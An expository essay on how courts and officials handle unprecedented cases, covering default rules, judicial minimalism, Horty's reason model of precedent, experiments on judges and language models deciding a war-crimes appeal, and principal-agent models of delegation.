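How much a default rule matters depends on how soon judges turn to it. American courts now tend to apply the rule of lenity only if "grievous" ambiguity remains after they have tried every other aid to interpretation. Shadgett (2022) objects that this has left the rule with little independent force. Judges may also let a tiebreaker influence them before there is a tie. Samaha (2018) gave about one hundred appellate judges hypothetical cases to test whether they could reserve lower-ranked sources for breaking ties. The study found little sign that a statute's drafting history had improperly influenced them in a trade-name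 dispute, but it did find evidence of such influence in an election case.

Courts also need a default for their own tied votes. When the US Supreme Court divides evenly, the lower court's judgment stands. In *Supreme Stalemates*, Willett counts 33 states that instead bring in substitute judges to avoid or break ties.

Default rules differ in how much they settle for later cases. A court that applies lenity has interpreted the statute, and later defendants can rely on that interpretation. A judgment that rests on the burden of proof settles only the dispute before the court, so parties in a later case may raise the same question with better evidence.

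### Narrow rulings

A court may also answer the question but say as little as possible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this judicial minimalism and defends it in *One Case at a Time* (1999). A minimalist ruling is narrow, because it covers little beyond the facts of the case, and shallow, because it avoids deep theory. Judges who disagree about why free speech matters may still agree that a particular speaker should win. If the judges are wrong, a narrow ruling does less damage, and legislators can still deal with the wider problem. Sunstein thinks minimalism is most valuable when facts are changing quickly or the judges know little about them.

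One objection to minimalism is that it leaves everyone else without guidance. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) that the Supreme Court hears too few cases to develop the law one dispute at a time. Lower courts then decide the open questions differently, and people cannot plan. After *Pierson*, a Long Island hunter knew that chasing a fox was not enough to own it, but could not be sure how badly he had to wound it. A narrow ruling saves effort for the court that issues it but leaves later courts and litigants to settle the remaining questions.

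Sunstein accepts that wide rulings are better where people need to plan. The choice between a narrow and a wide ruling should therefore depend on how often the question will come up again and how much the judges already know. A narrow ruling suits a rare dispute about a new technology, but not a question that thousands of tax offices face every week.

### Interim relief

When a court needs time, it can order the parties to keep things as they are, or to restore an earlier position, until it reaches a final judgment. American lawyers call the usual order a preliminary injunction. Whether a court grants one depends heavily on irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment cannot put right, such as the demolition of a house or the death of a patient. The loss of a week's rent normally doesn't qualify, because it can be repaid.

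In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the federal judge Richard Posner put the test into a formula. Let *P* be the probability that the claimant will win at trial, *H*c the irreparable harm to the claimant if the court wrongly refuses the order, and *H*d the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. The court should grant the order if:

*P* × *H*c > (1 − *P*) × *H*d

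Suppose a claimant has a 30% chance of winning and would suffer a loss of 100 if wrongly refused an order, while a mistaken order would cause the defendant a loss of 20. The expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the expected loss from granting is 0.7 × 20 = 14. The court should therefore grant the order, even though the claimant will probably lose the case. The formula makes the stakes explicit, but *P*, the claimant's chance of winning, is hard to estimate in an unprecedented case because there are no similar cases to count.

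The Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales. Claimants must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour one. The claimant in the example above would probably fail that test. It protects defendants from weak claims, but it makes interim relief less useful where the law is most uncertain.

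Courts can make an interim order easier to undo by requiring the claimant to deposit money that will cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. But they cannot always preserve both sides' positions. If parents refuse a blood transfusion for a child who will die by morning without it, waiting has the same effect as ruling for the parents, so the judge has to decide the main question that night.

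### A court that declined to answer

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, once left part of a question undecided partly because the law was unclear, which French judges may not do. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court may decline requests for advisory opinions, but it voted thirteen to one to answer this one.

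According to its official summary, the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) found no treaty or custom that specifically authorised nuclear weapons and none that banned them completely. The judges concluded that using them would "generally" violate the rules that protect civilians and soldiers in war, but could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. They voted on these two conclusions together and split seven to seven, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the matter. The seven judges who voted against did not agree on an alternative. Three of them had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, while Judges Schwebel and Guillaume thought that use could be lawful in extreme cases.

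This broke sharply with practice. *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited* (Morita, 2017) cites an 1875 resolution by the Institute of International Law that tribunals may not refuse to decide because the facts or the law are unclear. It also cites the legal scholar Julius Stone, who found no clear refusal in over 150 years of international arbitration. Tribunals had filled gaps instead. For example, when fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in Washington State, the arbitrators found no international precedent on air pollution, so they borrowed from US Supreme Court decisions on disputes between American states.

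Rosalyn Higgins objected strongly in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996), writing that the court had sometimes declined to answer for reasons of propriety or procedure, but never because the law was deficient. She argued that rules on self-defence and the conduct of war existed, and that if they conflicted, the judge's task was "precisely to decide" which one applied. She also complained that the majority had never worked through those rules step by step. Schwebel thought the court would have done better to give no opinion.

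Judge Vereshchetin defended the result. The General Assembly had asked the court to state the law, and no litigants were waiting for a judgment, so he thought the court should not fill a gap. This is a good answer to Portalis's argument that disputes cannot wait, but a weaker one to Higgins, who denied that there was a gap. War on the Rocks' *Does the Legality of Nuclear War Matter?* defends the result on practical grounds, arguing that the nuclear powers would have ignored a total ban and that this would have damaged the court's authority in later cases.

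The judges also disagreed about what their silence meant. Guillaume reasoned that where the law gives no guidance, sovereign states remain free to act, so the opinion implicitly permitted nuclear weapons as a last resort. Bedjaoui, who had voted for the same paragraph, insisted that nobody should read it as opening the way to lawful use. Guillaume applied a default rule that the court had not adopted. A court that declines to answer should at least state which rule applies in the meantime, because otherwise each side will assume the one that suits it.

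Bedjaoui hoped that states would repair the law themselves. *Looking Back* (Burroughs, 2016) describes how the opinion influenced a later diplomatic campaign about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning the weapons, but the treaty binds only the states that join it, and the nuclear powers have not joined.

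## How does reasoning from similar cases settle a new one, and does it bind the judge?

Judges who have no rule for a case usually look for a decided case that resembles it. The arbitrators in the smelter dispute did this when they drew on lawsuits between American states. But a new case often resembles two old ones that were decided in opposite ways.

### A cabin on the night boat

On 17 June 1889 Harry Adams took a night steamer from New York to Albany. He locked his cabin door, fastened the windows and went to sleep, leaving $160 in his clothes. A thief took the money, apparently by reaching in through the window. A jury found that Adams had not been careless and that $160 was a reasonable amount to carry on the journey. But he had not proved that the steamboat company was careless, so he could recover the money only if the law treated the company as an insurer, liable for theft even when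 it was not at fault.

The common law had long treated innkeepers as insurers of their guests' money. But New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had already held in *Carpenter* that a passenger robbed at night in a railway sleeping car must prove negligence. The judges now had to decide whether a steamboat cabin was more like a room at an inn or a berth on a train.

Judge O'Brien, in *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), chose the inn as the closer comparison, and all his colleagues agreed. He explained that innkeepers were insurers because guests have to trust them and they have unusual opportunities to rob their guests. A steamboat company that rents out private rooms has the same opportunities, so its boat was for practical purposes "a floating inn". He thought a sleeping car was different because the berth was open, the passenger bought it as an extra to an ordinary railway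 ticket, and nobody expected to be as safe there as behind a locked door.

Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, described this kind of reasoning in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) as three steps. The judge notices a similarity between two cases, states the rule implicit in the earlier one, and applies that rule to the later one. O'Brien noticed that inn guests and cabin passengers both pay for a private room to sleep in. He took the innkeeper cases to mean that a business with this much power over its sleeping customers must insure their money, and he applied that rule to the steamboat company. Levi stressed that the rule changes as judges apply it, so after many comparisons it can differ greatly from the original.

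The choice was less obvious than O'Brien made it sound. If innkeepers are insurers because sleeping travellers are easy to rob, a passenger in an open berth needs the rule more than one behind a locked door. O'Brien answered that the berth passenger does not expect such protection, but what passengers expect depends partly on what courts have made companies pay for. He had a better argument from a closer case. A steamboat company was already an insurer of its passengers' trunks, including a reasonable amount of travelling money inside them. The company would have owed Adams his $160 if he had packed it in a trunk, and it is hard to see why keeping it in his trousers should change that.

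### The same case and a similar case

Lawyers treat *Carpenter* and the old innkeeper cases differently because a precedent binds only in what they call the same case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two cases are the same if the facts of the later one fall within the ruling of the earlier one. If *Carpenter* ruled that no company carrying passengers overnight is liable without negligence, Adams's case fell within that ruling, and O'Brien had to follow or distinguish it. If it ruled only on sleeping cars, it did not bind him. The innkeeper cases were only similar, since a steamboat is not an inn, so he was free to reject the comparison.

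A judge who distinguishes a precedent replaces its ruling with a narrower one. The narrower ruling must keep every element of the old one and add something, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. On the broad reading of *Carpenter*, O'Brien could have ruled that overnight carriers are liable only for negligence unless the passenger has a private, locked room. The railway would still have won *Carpenter*. Even a lower court that cannot overrule a supreme court's ruling may narrow it in this way.

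Analogies bind judges less strongly than precedents do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an old common-law rule under which a man who forced sex on his wife was not guilty of rape. By the twentieth century many lawyers found the rule objectionable, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. Judges have to apply a bad precedent to the cases it covers until someone with authority overrules it, but they do not have to extend its reasoning to other cases. The strength of an analogy also depends on the question. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, but like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery.

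### Agreeing without a theory

O'Brien's colleagues all joined his opinion, but they need not have agreed on why innkeepers should be insurers. One judge might have wanted to stop crews from conspiring with thieves. Another might have thought that a company can spread the cost of thefts over all its fares, while a single traveller cannot. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement incompletely theorized. People accept an outcome, and perhaps a modest principle, without settling the deeper theory. The shallow rulings he favours rely on such agreement.

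He thinks analogy suits courts because it makes such agreements easy to reach. Judges with different moral and political views have to decide cases together, and people are often surer about particular cases than about any theory that would explain them.

The agreement lasts only as long as the theories support the same outcome. Suppose the thief had been another passenger whom no crew could have spotted. A judge worried about dishonest crews would then have little reason to hold the company liable, whereas a judge who wants to spread losses would have as much reason as before. *Adams* would not settle which purpose counts. Agreement also doesn't prove that the outcome is right, as Sunstein accepts, because judges may share a prejudice as easily as an insight.

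### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty's reason model specifies exactly when past decisions leave a judge a choice. His paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* sets out the model, and his book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) develops it further.

The model describes a case by its factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, defines a factor as a stereotyped pattern of facts that tends to favour one side. A decided case then has three parts:

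- *X*, the set of all factors present in the case
- *s*, the side that won
- *U*, the court's reason, meaning the factors in *X* favouring *s* that the court thought sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side

Each decision ranks some sets of factors above others. Let *V* be any set of the loser's factors that were present in *X*, and let *W* be any set of factors for the winning side that includes all of *U*. The decision then implies:

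*V* < *W*

This means that *W* outweighs *V*. The definition covers more than the exact sets in the case because a reason that outweighs all the loser's factors should also outweigh only some of them, and adding factors on the winner's side should not weaken that reason.

A collection of cases is inconsistent if it implies both *V* < *W* and *W* < *V* for some sets *V* and *W*. When the existing collection is consistent, a judge may decide a new case for a given side, and for a given reason, only if adding that decision keeps the collection consistent. The precedents force the outcome if only one side can win under this test; otherwise, the judge is free to decide for either side.

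As a small example, we can reduce the two New York cases to four factors. Two favour the traveller: *room* (the traveller had a private, locked room) and *bed* (the traveller paid for a place to sleep). Two favour the company: *cash* (the traveller kept the money instead of handing it over) and *extra* (the company sold the sleeping place as an extra on a railway ticket). Suppose O'Brien's reason was *room* and the reason in *Carpenter* was *extra*. The last two rows of the table are invented cases.

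| Case | For the traveller | For the company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat cabin (*Adams*) | room, bed | cash | Traveller won, because of *room* |
| Sleeping berth (*Carpenter*) | bed | cash, extra | Company won, because of *extra* |
| Private cabin on an afternoon boat | room | cash | Forced: traveller must win |
| Locked compartment on a night train | room, bed | cash, extra | Free: either may win |

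*Adams* implies {cash} < {room}, and *Carpenter* implies {bed} < {extra}. On the afternoon boat, the only factor in the company's favour is *cash*. Ruling for the company would therefore imply {room} < {cash}, which contradicts *Adams*. The case differs from *Adams* because the passenger did not pay for a bed, but the judge must still rule for the passenger.

In the night train case, by contrast, the judge may rule for either side, but not for just any reason. A ruling for the traveller because of *room* would imply {cash, extra} < {room}, which is consistent with the earlier decisions because none put *extra* above *room*. A ruling for the company because of *extra* would imply {room, bed} < {extra}, which is also consistent with them because *Adams* involved no extra ticket. But the traveller cannot win because of *bed* alone, since *Carpenter* ranked *extra* above *bed*, and the company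 cannot win because of *cash* alone, since *Adams* ranked *room* above *cash*. Whichever side wins, the ruling adds a new ranking for later judges.

Horty has described a simpler result model, which leaves out the court's stated reason and treats all the winner's factors as necessary. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) presents it as a special case of the reason model. The result model forces an outcome only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one in every respect. Under it, *Adams* would imply only {cash} < {room, bed}, and the afternoon boat would be a free case because the passenger had no bed. So courts that explain their decisions constrain later judges more than courts that only announce a winner.

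The reason model also explains how judges distinguish earlier cases. If the judge in the night-train case sides with the traveller, a lawyer would say that the judge has distinguished *Carpenter* by adding an exception for private rooms. Horty proves that an account in which judges modify earlier rules in this way permits the same decisions as one in which they keep the rankings of reasons consistent. He prefers to describe precedent in terms of rankings, with courts building a shared order of priority among reasons, each adding a little as disputes arise.

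Checking whether a case is free is a formal test of whether it is genuinely new, and a much better test than asking whether it differs from earlier cases. The gatekeeper who had to refer anything new could not apply the order because every case is new in some respect. With a list of factors and a record of past decisions, the gatekeeper could check whether each outcome would be consistent with the record, and ask the department only if both would be.

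### Who chooses the factors?

The model depends on a list of factors that it does not supply. Suppose a steamboat company puts a free safe in every cabin and a passenger ignores it. If the list contains no factor for safes, the model will treat the theft as identical to the one in *Adams* and force a ruling for the passenger, although most lawyers would want to think about the safe. An incomplete list can therefore make a new case look settled, while a list that is too long can make a settled case look new. If a judge may count the colour of the carpet as a factor for the company, a blue carpet in the cabin is enough to leave the judge free to rule either way.

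The level of detail matters just as much. Suppose the list combined a locked cabin and an open berth into a single factor, "a place to sleep", and left out how the company sold it. *Adams* and *Carpenter* would then have the same factors but opposite outcomes, and the record would be inconsistent from the start.

Real records do contain conflicts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade-secret law in which a court ruled for the defendant even though the plaintiff's case was stronger than one an earlier plaintiff had won. Precedent may then require a third case to be decided for both sides. The paper deals with such conflicts by considering when each court decided and which court ranks higher. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a generalised version of the reason model that still works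 when the record contains contradictions. A judge in such a system can reasonably tolerate the old conflicts and avoid adding new ones.

Even a perfect list of factors would not settle the night train case, because the factors have no numerical weights and the record contains no ranking of *room* against *extra*. The judge has to work out that ranking, which is either the small act of legislation Hart described or the search for the best justification Dworkin described.

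### Is analogy only a hidden rule?

Some scholars think analogy contributes nothing of its own to a judge's decision. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) that a judge who compares a steamboat with an inn either has a rule in mind, such as "whoever rents out private bedrooms insures the guests' money", or simply feels that the two are alike. On their view, if the judge has a rule, the rule decides the case and the comparison is unnecessary. If the judge has only a feeling, it is an intuition that nobody else can check and that cannot constrain the judge.

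They make a similar complaint about distinguishing, in which a judge is supposed to narrow an old ruling only by adding to it. They argue that a judge who wants a forbidden rule can always rephrase it as an equivalent one that satisfies the conditions. Alexander and Kenneth Kress have also argued that if some past decisions were wrong, a principle that explains them all must be wrong too, and that it is strange to apply that principle to a new case rather than a correct principle.

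Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher at Harvard, accepts in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996) that a good analogy relies on a rule, but he argues that the judge still needs the comparison to find that rule. The judge looks at the cases, guesses a rule that would sort them correctly, and tests it against the reasons for having such a rule, revising the rule or the reasons if they do not fit, before applying the rule to the new case. In *Adams*, "whoever gives customers a place to sleep insures their money" would be a poor guess because it contradicts *Carpenter*. Limiting the rule to "whoever rents out private bedrooms" removes the contradiction, but the judge must still check whether the danger of plunder really is greater, or the trust deeper, where the room is private.

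Grant Lamond's *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) denies that the judge needs a hidden rule. It treats a precedent as a decision that certain reasons outweighed others on the facts of one case. Later judges must treat that decision as correct, even if they disagree with it. They can distinguish it by pointing to a new fact that changes the balance of reasons, but a trivial difference is not enough. Nor can they rely on a fact that was already present in the first case, since that would imply that the first court got the balance wrong.

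Horty's model supports Lamond by showing that a precedent can constrain judges without a fixed rule or a feeling that the cases are alike. In the afternoon-boat case, anyone with the list of factors can verify that the company must lose. But the sceptics can still ask how the factors are chosen. Deciding that a locked door is a factor and green paint is not takes either a rule or a judgment, and a judge who chooses the factors also controls the outcome. Precedent seems to constrain judges to the extent that the profession already agrees on which differences matter. That agreement is strongest in familiar fields and weakest in the unprecedented cases where judges rely on analogy most.

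According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sherwin argued in 1999 that reasoning by analogy has practical benefits. It leads judges to consider a wider range of facts than the dispute in front of them, exposes them to what other judges thought, and discourages sudden departures. Analogy could have these benefits even if it has no special logic.

### Do people see the similarities they want to see?

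When lawyers must judge for themselves which differences between cases matter, their politics may affect their judgment. Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson tested this in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007) by asking undergraduates and law students to read about a discrimination dispute and rate how similar various earlier cases were to it. Participants' policy views influenced their ratings mainly when an earlier case was moderately similar to the dispute. When a case was clearly similar or clearly different, people with opposed views tended to rate it alike.

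Students may be easier to sway than judges. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, a study by Dan Kahan and others, compared 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public. Both groups were polarised on issues such as climate change and marijuana, but only the public split along those lines when interpreting statutes. Professional training may therefore protect judges from this bias, although interpreting a statute is a different task from rating how similar two cases are.

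A judge can also compare a new case only with the cases someone has found. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) had law students write Wikipedia articles about decided cases. Judges cited a case more often when it had an article, and the articles influenced the wording of their judgments. An article doesn't change a case's legal merit, so part of the apparent influence of precedent comes from how easy it is to find.

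### Does a precedent change the decision?

Judges write as though precedents decided their cases, but they may decide on other grounds and look for supporting precedents afterwards. Experimenters can test whether precedents affect decisions by giving judges the same case with different precedents.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied a separate army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries, knowing that it was killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law requires such help to be "specifically directed" at a crime. The prosecution conceded that if it does, the general had to go free.

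Each judge received one of two real decisions by the tribunal's appeal judges. *Šainović* had rejected the requirement after a long review of the law. *Vasiljević* had included it in a definition but never discussed it at length, so it was a weaker precedent for the defence. The experimenters also varied details about the general that had no bearing on his guilt, as the study's *Online Appendix* shows. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who went on to chair a nationalist party.

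Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of precedent, but judges upheld the two defendants' convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent. Law professors who saw the design had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. Only about eight judges were assigned to each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant, so chance could have greatly affected the results.

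Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to other countries in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* The paper, published in a journal the next year as *Judges in the Lab*, covered 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, with the American results taken from the earlier study. Outside the United States, some judges received a third, much stronger precedent for the defence. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision in the case on which the exercise was based, so its facts were identical. In Horty's terms, a judge bound by it would have had to acquit.

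Most judges upheld the conviction anyway. The rate was only six percentage points lower with the identical-facts precedent than with the one favouring the prosecution (*p* = 0.16), and five points lower with the weak defence precedent (*p* = 0.19). Both differences could easily have arisen by chance. Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's (*p* = 0.06). They also proposed a prison term after seeing an arbitrary example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and the example influenced their answers (rank correlation 0.16, *p* < 0.01).

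Precedent had no stronger effect on judges in common-law countries, where it officially binds. American judges upheld the conviction more often with the weak defence precedent than with the prosecution's, and every Indian judge who received the strong defence precedent upheld the conviction. Chinese judges, analysed separately, did respond to precedent. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, there was a gap of eleven points, which was still compatible with chance (*p* = 0.14).

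Spamann and colleagues conclude that any effect of precedent is not much larger than the effect of irrelevant details, but their data are also consistent with a substantial effect. They compared the odds of upholding the conviction under the prosecution's precedent with the odds under the strongest defence precedent, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 4.0. If 85% of judges upheld the conviction under the prosecution's precedent, a ratio of 4 would mean that about 59% upheld it under the defence precedent, a difference of 26 percentage points.

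Other work suggests that the weak effect of law is more robust than the strong effect of sympathy. The 45 percent gap between the two generals shrank to nine points in the larger sample. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a domestic car-accident case. They varied the law, whether it was a precise rule or a flexible standard, and how sympathetic the parties were. They found no sympathy effect, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered or that rules constrained judges more than standards. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few direct experiments on the subject and called the effect of law "puzzlingly weak".

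### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Records from real courts look quite different. In *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, Chen and Frankenreiter used the random assignment of federal appeal judges to cases, which means that chance partly determines which precedents the judges set. They looked at lawsuits already under way in lower courts when a higher court ruled. If the higher court had decided on the merits and the two cases were in the same area of law, the lower courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule as the higher court had.

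The findings may conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory judges played members of an appeal chamber, and the precedent came from the same chamber. Judges generally feel freer to depart from their equals than from their superiors. A trial judge who ignores a higher court can also expect a reversal and perhaps career damage, but the volunteers in the experiment were anonymous and faced neither.

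The exercise also left out much of what makes a precedent effective. The judges worked alone for less than an hour on unfamiliar international law, with no colleagues to persuade and no hearing at which counsel could press them about an awkward case. Every case involved a man who had knowingly supplied an army that was murdering civilians, and a strong wish to convict may have outweighed any effect of law. The experiment also could not capture disputes that the parties settle because a precedent is clear. Spamann and colleagues acknowledge that precedent clearly matters in many real cases, and every American court followed *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) after the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. But Spamann and colleagues also point out that *Obergefell* itself cited more than a hundred earlier decisions, none directly on point, and they suspect that such citations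 have little influence on the result.

On this evidence, recent rulings by a higher court on the same question change what judges decide. It is much less clear that analogies from more distant cases do, and a judge in an unprecedented case has only those analogies.

### The same case given to language models

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared how 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the war-crimes appeal. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse.

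Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent and not by the defendant's character. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, with little success. Posner and Saran say the model followed the law more accurately than the judges, but they leave open whether that made it a better judge. The students followed the precedent too, and few people would appoint them as judges. An experienced judge may have good reason not to let a phrase in an earlier opinion free a man who armed killers, or may simply dislike him, and the experiment doesn't show which. The tribunal's decisions and the original study were also public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them.

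The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner also discussed a follow-up using the car-accident case. A GPT model had to decide which state's law applied. Human judges had made legal errors under both a rule and a standard, but the model made none under either.

In a broader comparison, Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, gave six sets of short cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, for about 50,000 decisions in all. Each case set a legal rule against a fair result. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rule when told to do justice. Adding precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

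This looks like the opposite of the war-crimes result, in which precedent influenced the model but not the judges. A likely explanation is that precedent served a different purpose in each study. The tribunal's statute did not define aiding and abetting, so GPT-4o had to take the definition from the precedent. A model given a clear rule and told to apply it has less need for precedent. If that is right, these models were following whatever text looked most authoritative, and neither study shows how well they would weigh competing analogies when the authorities leave both outcomes open. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

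Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Consistency is good when the precedents force an outcome. In the night train case they do not, so a hundred judges would probably try several answers, and an appeal court could compare how each had worked. A hundred copies of one model would be more likely to all give the same answer, even if it was a bad one.

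## How much should be left to the official on the spot?

In the night train case, past decisions leave the judge free to rule for either side. Gatekeepers, licensing officers and police officers have that kind of freedom every day, usually with no lawyers there to argue about how they use it. People who disagree about how much discretion these officials should have often mean different things by the word.

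### Judgment and free choice

Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion" in 1967. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion only in a weak sense, because the order sets a standard and he needs judgment to apply it. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for his choice. Dworkin's second weak sense applies when nobody can overturn an official's decision. A baseball umpire may have the final say on whether a runner is out, but he must still follow the rulebook and can get the call wrong.

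Officials with strong discretion can still be criticized for how they use it. A sergeant who is ordered to pick five men and picks them out of spite has obeyed the order, but anyone can call his choice unfair. The standards behind that criticism come from outside the order, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Whether officials are given a standard to apply or told to use their own judgment affects what a supervisor can do afterwards. If the parks department tells its gatekeeper to admit only vehicles that will not disturb other visitors, it can later tell the gatekeeper that admitting a noisy go-kart was a mistake. If it tells the gatekeeper to use their own judgment about small vehicles, it can only say that it would have chosen differently, and perhaps write a standard for next time.

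### Rules and standards

The department must also decide how much to settle in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content an official decides afterwards, when applying them to what somebody did. "No vehicle over 20 kilograms" is a rule, and "no vehicle that disturbs visitors" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the problem first, while standards take more work to apply, because the official has to investigate each case.

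Suppose a rule costs the department $3,000 to research and write, and $2 of staff time per case to apply. A standard costs $200 to write and $30 per case to apply. The total costs are equal at 100 cases, since (3,000 − 200) ÷ (30 − 2) = 100.

| Number of cases | Cost with a rule | Cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 brass bands | $3,008 | $320 |
| 100 cases of any kind | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 5,000 electric scooters | $13,000 | $150,200 |

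The department should write a rule for scooters and leave brass bands to a standard. Variety favors a standard, just as rarity does. If the 5,000 vehicles were of 500 types, ten of each, and every type needed its own $3,000 investigation, the rules would cost over $1.5 million, while the standard would still cost $150,200.

These figures don't include the effect on the public. Parents can look up a weight limit to find out whether a toy car is allowed, but under a standard they have to guess what the gatekeeper will decide, or pay for advice when more is at stake. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules for common activities, but matters less for rare ones because few people need to know the answer.

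People often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A 20-kilogram limit keeps out a heavy but silent wheelchair and lets in a light but deafening model aircraft. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when lawmakers supply the detail. The weight limit works badly because it lacks detail, and a longer rule could mention wheelchairs and noise. But its drafters would have to think of such cases in advance, and they have not thought of the unprecedented ones. A standard lets the department postpone the decision until somebody has the facts.

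### When should the head office delegate?

The official who supplies those facts may not want what the head office wants. Economists study this problem with a model of a principal, who has authority, and an agent, who has local knowledge.

Suppose the right time to end a park concert depends each evening on the weather, the crowd and the neighbours, and is equally likely to be any moment between eight and ten o'clock. The gatekeeper can see the right time but wants to go home, and always prefers to stop *b* hours earlier, where *b* is the gatekeeper's bias. The loss on any evening is the square of the error, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

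If the department delegates, the gatekeeper always ends the concert *b* hours too early, and the loss is *b*². If it decides without local knowledge, its best choice is the average, nine o'clock. Its expected loss is then the average squared distance between nine o'clock and the right time, which is the variance, σ². The department should delegate when:

*b*² < σ²

If the best time to stop the music is equally likely to be any moment in a two-hour range, a fixed closing time of nine causes an average loss equal to the variance, which is 2² ÷ 12, or about 0.33. A gatekeeper who stops the music 12 minutes (0.2 hours) too early causes a loss of 0.04, so the department should delegate. One who stops it 45 minutes too early causes a loss of 0.56, so the fixed time would be better. The two options are equally good when the gatekeeper's bias is about 35 minutes.

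The department could also keep the decision and ask the gatekeeper to report conditions by telephone, which is a simple form of referral. This would be ideal if the gatekeeper reported honestly, but one who wants to leave early will exaggerate the rain, and the department will discount the reports. With a 12-minute bias, the most the gatekeeper can credibly convey is whether the right time is before or after 9:24. The department then ends the concert at 8:42 or 9:42, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right time is exactly 9:24, the gatekeeper would like to stop at 9:12, which is half an hour from either choice, and so has no reason to lie. The expected loss is about 0.12, much less than with a fixed time but three times the loss from letting the gatekeeper decide.

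*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this result is fairly general. A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the concert example, the gatekeeper's reports become useless at a bias of 30 minutes, while delegation still beats a fixed time at a bias of 34 minutes. So whenever the reports are of any use, the department should let the gatekeeper decide. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

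Delegation has this advantage only when the decision can vary by degrees. Many officials instead grant or refuse something. *Accept or Reject*, a study of such yes-or-no decisions, finds that a principal with no information of its own gets the same outcome whether it delegates to a biased agent or asks that agent for a recommendation. In that case referral only adds delay. Referral becomes useful when the head office knows something the official does not, or can check the official's account against photographs or documents. Neither model allows for such checking.

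### What novelty does to the calculation

A new situation raises σ, because the head office has no past cases from which to estimate the right answer. Suppose someone proposes the park's first drone display, and the right time to end it could fall anywhere in a four-hour window instead of a two-hour one. The variance then rises from 0.33 to 1.33, so the department can tolerate a bias of up to about 69 minutes. This is the best argument for leaving new problems to the person who can see them.

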